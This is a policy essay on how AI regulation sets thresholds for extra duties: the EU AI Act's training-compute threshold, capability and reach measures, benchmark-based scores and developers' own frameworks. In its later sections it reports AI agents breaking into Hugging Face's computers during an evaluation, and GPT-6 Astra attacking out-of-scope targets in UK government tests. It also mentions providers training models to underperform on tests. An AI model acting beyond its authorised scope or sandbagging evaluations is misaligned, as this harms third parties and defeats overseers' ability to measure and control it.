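Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add other indicators without new legislation. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argued that 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also proposed reviews twice a year and favoured a permanent expert body to monitor developments in between.

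The number of models that the current threshold covers is uncertain. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. The Joint Research Centre study gives forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 that range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to help the Commission much in planning its staff.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

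LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

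In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to delay rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. The amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In October, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have changed the compute threshold by late November.

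Limited staff is a reason to prioritize some models, but it is not evidence that the others are safe. The Commission could keep the threshold at 10²⁵ and examine most notifications only briefly. A provider whose new model is well behind the most advanced ones can already use the rebuttal procedure, though preparing the evidence costs money. France and Germany's objection is stronger for small companies, which have fewer staff to do this work.

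California requires its Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The compute threshold changes only if the legislature passes a new law, so these reviews may have as little effect as the SEC's reviews of the dollar thresholds for accredited investors.

### Critics and compute used after training

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are likely to fail, because smaller models often outperform larger ones and developers can improve a model with better data and methods. She also objected that the levels have no clear scientific basis and may soon be outdated.

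Erben and colleagues agree that the levels need a clearer justification and regular revision. They answer the objection about small models by noting that the Commission can designate them individually. But the Commission can only designate models it knows about, and providers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold, so this answer is much less convincing for obscure small models than for well-known ones.

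Improvements after the main training run add to the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's abilities by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match an unimproved one trained with 10²⁵ or more, even though the improvements added little to its compute count.

Users can also make a model perform better by using more inference compute, the compute used each time the model runs. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token it produces, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong.

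The EU counts inference compute only when the provider uses it to improve the model before release, for example to generate private training data. Erben and colleagues consider later use outside the scope of a threshold for developers. A practical reason to exclude it is that nobody knows before release how much compute each user will spend. But the same training compute now corresponds to a range of abilities, depending on how much inference compute is used. Evaluators can partly allow for this by testing a model with generous inference compute, but only if someone has already selected the model for testing.

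### Which features of other exemptions carry over

The FDA could derive its packaging threshold from risk because it had potency data on known carcinogens and had chosen an acceptable level of risk. Neither condition holds for compute. Scaling laws link compute to errors in predicting text, but no comparable data link it to deaths or financial losses. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is closer to EPA's limit for new chemicals, which officials set by judgement, although EPA had far more past cases to draw on. Regulators could begin to build the missing evidence by collecting evaluation results and incident reports together with compute figures.

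Graded duties, like the EU's for chemicals, work when the cheaper parts of a review detect some of the harm. Regulators can also grade the duties on AI developers, since documentation costs much less than a thorough evaluation. The EU already has two steps, but the second starts at a hundred times the training compute of the first, so the provider of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has the same duties as the provider of one trained with 2 × 10²³. An intermediate step could require a few inexpensive tests for dangerous abilities, if such tests prove reliable enough to be worth their cost.

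**Aggregation.** Counting a producer's units together stops it from staying below a threshold by splitting them, if regulators can tell which units belong together. They largely can within one AI company, because the EU counts all of a provider's work on a model. This is harder when several companies contribute to a model or when one model learns from another. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to comply technically while avoiding its purpose. Regulators can compare a developer's two compute estimates, protect whistleblowers and investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such performance may also come from an efficient method, so it doesn't prove misreporting, though it is a reason to ask questions.

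**Indexing.** A price index suits thresholds in money because inflation has a published measure and requires a correction in one direction. A compute threshold would have to rise as the largest training runs grow, but fall as training becomes more efficient. Indexing is therefore suitable only if lawmakers have decided that the threshold should follow the most advanced models. They could, for example, set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. But companies control much of the information about these runs, so a developer could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Other developers would also find it hard to plan, because a rival's announcement could change their duties.

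EPA could exclude PFAS from its small-volume exemption because officials can recognise them from their chemical structure. Regulators can likewise recognise some specialised AI models from their training data. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Regulators can't identify dangerous general-purpose models this way, because the training data cover almost everything and may not reveal a dangerous ability, so they need tests of the models themselves.

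EPA could count its PFAS exemptions because companies already had the necessary information and had to send it. AI developers also have the necessary information, since they must estimate their compute to know whether they have passed a threshold. But EU law does not require providers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the Commission routinely. They must keep technical documentation and supply it on request, and providers of many open-source models are exempt from this duty.

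Existing publication duties do not fully make up for this. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A short notice giving each model's name, training compute and release date would take little effort. The Commission could use these notices to count the models just below 10²⁵ FLOP, and officials could test a sample to find out whether any are as capable as models above the threshold.

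## Capability and reach thresholds for AI

A capability threshold triggers extra duties for AI models that can do certain things, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, while a reach threshold triggers them for models that many people use. In the break-even formula, capability affects h, the expected harm per user, and reach is N, the number of users. Training compute is only a proxy for capability.

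| Measure | When the developer knows it | What a threshold on it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | A small model that is unusually able |
| Capability | After training, and sometimes only after release | An ability that the tests do not bring out |
| Reach | After release | A dangerous model with few users |

Only some harms grow with the number of users. If slanted answers cost each user the equivalent of 10 cents a year, a model with 50 million users does $5 million of harm a year and one with 5,000 users does $500. But if a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, one such user is enough. A reach threshold therefore suits harms like slanted answers but would miss harms like the cyberattack.

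### Designation below the EU's compute threshold

In EU law, the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP stands in for a capability test. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. The Commission can also classify a model this way by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

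The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce:

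- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria or set a passing score. *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, and the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission can therefore respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee, but providers cannot predict whether their models will be designated.

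The only number in the annex concerns reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number meets one criterion but does not by itself put the model in the class. Each business counts as one user, whether it is a sole trader or a company whose app brings the model to five million people, just as a fund with many investors counts as one holder of record.

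According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if new reasons have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Its guidance on the Act does not name any model designated below the compute threshold.

As Article 52 is worded, a provider must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below the compute threshold. But the Act does not specify which tests to use or what score would qualify, so a provider may not know that its model is covered, and has little reason to find out. The Commission can also learn of such models from its scientific panel or through its new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but it has few people to examine them. The evaluation unit had a staff of 36, according to *EU AI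 Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### A score for high-impact capabilities

One way to fill this gap is to combine a model's results on several standard tests, known as benchmarks, into one score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre as outside experts, and their proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

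1. The regulator collects the benchmark results of many models. The study's example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (K), difficult science questions (Q), mathematics (M) and short programming tasks (P).
2. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between the models. The study treats this combination as a measure of general ability.
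3. The regulator chooses a reference model on the borderline and uses its score as the threshold.

With each result written as a fraction, the example gives

Score = 2.60·K + 3.27·Q + 2.30·M + 1.98·P − 5.25.

The study uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as its reference model, with a score of 0.99. A model that gets 70% on general knowledge, 50% on science, 55% on mathematics and 90% on programming scores 1.25, which is above the threshold. One that gets 65%, 40%, 45% and 85% in the same areas scores 0.47.

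Most models would not need to take every test. In the study's illustration, a provider would first test its model on general knowledge and could stop if it scored below 65%. Otherwise, the provider would test it on science and mathematics, and could stop if the model did poorly. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests, which involve completing longer software projects using tools.

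A provider could stay below the threshold by training its model to do badly on the tests, or by running them carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that low scores would put off customers, but this deterrent is weak if the provider can advertise a higher score from a different set-up. They also argue that a regulator who gets a higher score with the same method should use that score, but this depends on the regulator having time to repeat the tests.

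The study recommends revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. One of its suggested benchmarks, a set of programming problems called SWE-bench Verified, soon turned out to be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

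The method suits the EU's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, but a general score is a poor test for a specific danger. For example, a model's results in mathematics and programming are weak evidence of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Counting a model's users

In a companion study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, which excludes those who only read an article it wrote. They are mainly concerned with bias, such as a political slant that could gradually shift public opinion if millions of people used the same model. They consider reach alone unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but think these smaller harms are almost certainly happening already, including from models far from the most advanced.

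Each company that offers a model would report every month how many people had used it more than a set number of times. It would count registered accounts where it could and internet addresses elsewhere. The authority would add up the reports for each model, so an open model with 400,000 users at each of five hosting companies would have a reach of 2 million. This total would count people who use several hosts more than once, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

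The study suggests that companies should start reporting once they have some thousands of users, which would probably cover hundreds of companies, and that reach should count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. Nobody has good figures on how users are distributed among models, so the study proposes that companies report for several months before the authority sets either threshold. It leaves open whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand these reports.

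Because reach is unknown before release, a reach threshold can trigger duties only afterwards, much as an American company must start publishing accounts once it has enough shareholders. The duties may also be poorly suited to the risks of wide use. Röttger and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models and found that its four main types of risk all came from advanced capabilities. The developer of a popular model without such capabilities would therefore have some duties that do little to reduce bias, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft.

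The study leaves out people who run a model on their own computers because there are too few of them to affect a count in the millions. This is reasonable when the concern is bias, but less so for deliberate misuse, which may take only one private copy.

### The thresholds that developers set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

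In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as reaching its High level for cyberattack capability, a step the model's system card describes as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the highest level, for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) records that OpenAI classed the model as Critical on 1 September. The release began two days later, but the classification changed its terms. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

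Anthropic has separate levels for AI help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Deciding whether significant help is enough to cross the level takes judgement, and Anthropic made that decision about a model it sells.

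Developers can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

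When EPA raised its limit for new chemicals, it had to publish a proposal and answer objections. An AI developer can revise its own threshold without doing either, and it has the most reason to do so when a rival is about to release a similar model. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to having third-party evaluators work inside their companies, the news agency ANI reported. Outside evaluators would help with the measurement, but the companies would still set the thresholds.

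### Why ability is harder to measure than weight

An AI model's test score, unlike an aircraft's weight, depends on how it is measured. The score changes with the software, called a harness, that presents the tasks to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers. If a law had set its threshold at 80%, Astra would have been below it with the first harness and above it with the second.

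The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. To rank models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities requires, evaluators should test every model under the same conditions. To find out whether a model is dangerous, they need the best result that a determined user could get from it. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify a fixed set-up because they only want to compare models, so their score could understate what a skilled user can get a model to do.

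METR, which evaluates AI models, measures ability by a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A month earlier, it had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short.

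Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one. A model may fail because the evaluators used the wrong harness or gave it too little time. Regulators can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous, or by treating a model as over the threshold when in doubt, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Six months later, Astra's score was nearly perfect under one harness. Regulators can keep weighing aircraft on the same scale if they calibrate it regularly, but a threshold based on benchmark scores may need a new test every six months.

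### What carries over from other exemptions

A limit on an aeroplane's stalling speed works because it restricts the force of a crash landing and because owners cannot easily change the stalling speed. Users can make an AI model more capable by giving it tools, extra training or more inference compute. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict all three, which makes the model's capability harder for users to change. But some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, and anyone who downloads them can remove the restrictions.

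NHTSA can let Zoox's robotaxis operate in more places as their safety record grows. Staged permission of this kind works only if the regulator knows how many units are in use, can stop them, and is confident that one unit can do only limited harm. A developer that hosts its model can count the users and cut them off. OpenAI, for instance, first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations. If 3 million trial conversations caused no serious harm, the developer could be about 95% confident that ordinary use causes it less than once in a million conversations. But the developer would learn little from the trial about an attacker who waits for the general release, and one attacker might do enormous damage. Staged release therefore works much better against accidents and bias than against deliberate misuse.

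None of these conditions holds for a model with public weights. Nobody knows how many copies exist, and the developer cannot recall them. If the Commission designated such a model a year after its release, the provider would take on new duties but the copies would keep running, so these models have to be tested before publication.

Medical devices lose their exemption from notification if they use a different fundamental technology from older devices, since experience with those devices no longer applies. A similar rule for AI would need a group of models with a known safety record, and new features that a developer can recognise. For example, a developer knows whether it has trained a model to operate a computer by itself, so a law could withdraw the exemption from any such model, whatever its training compute. But models often become more capable without an identifiable new feature, and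 customers can connect an old model to new tools. The safety record is also limited, because EU law requires model providers to report serious incidents only if their models have systemic risk.

Exemptions for wealthy or expert investors assume that the buyer bears the loss. In a cyberattack, someone else bears it, so the user's understanding of the product doesn't protect the victim. Restricted access to AI should instead require that the user is trustworthy and can keep the model secure. Wealth would be an especially bad test, because well-resourced attackers are the group that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could help. A developer can check that an applicant works for a hospital or a software company's security team, but it also has to watch for stolen accounts and employees who misuse their access. These checks are possible only while the developer controls access. Unlike an investor who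 resells restricted shares, a user who passes on a model's weights keeps a copy.

### Compute as the filter and capability as the test

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $100 million. If 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, are above the compute threshold, testing only those 40 costs $20 million. The threshold saves $80 million but misses one dangerous model, so it is worth using only if testing that model would have prevented less than $80 million of harm. Quick tests of the other 160 models at $5,000 each would add $800,000 and might find the missed model.

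Critics of compute thresholds can fairly object that the missed model may be the worst of the ten. A better filter would reduce this risk, and so would the Commission's power to designate models, if the Commission had the staff to look for candidates. Another objection is that capability tests are too unreliable to decide anything. That is a good reason to make it harder for a test to remove duties than to add them. EU law already does this to some extent, because the provider of a model above the compute threshold keeps its duties until it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

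Measures of capability also leave out what a model tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported later in September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two equally capable models could behave very differently, so evaluators need to test behaviour as well.

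The most serious objection is that a model can do harm before its release. An untested aeroplane can do little harm until someone flies it, but a developer runs its models throughout training and evaluation. According to METR's August report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation of their hacking ability. A duty that begins at release, or that depends on the result of the evaluation itself, would come too late to prevent such an attack. Controls on those early runs have to rest on what the developer knows beforehand, mainly the planned training compute and the abilities of its previous models.
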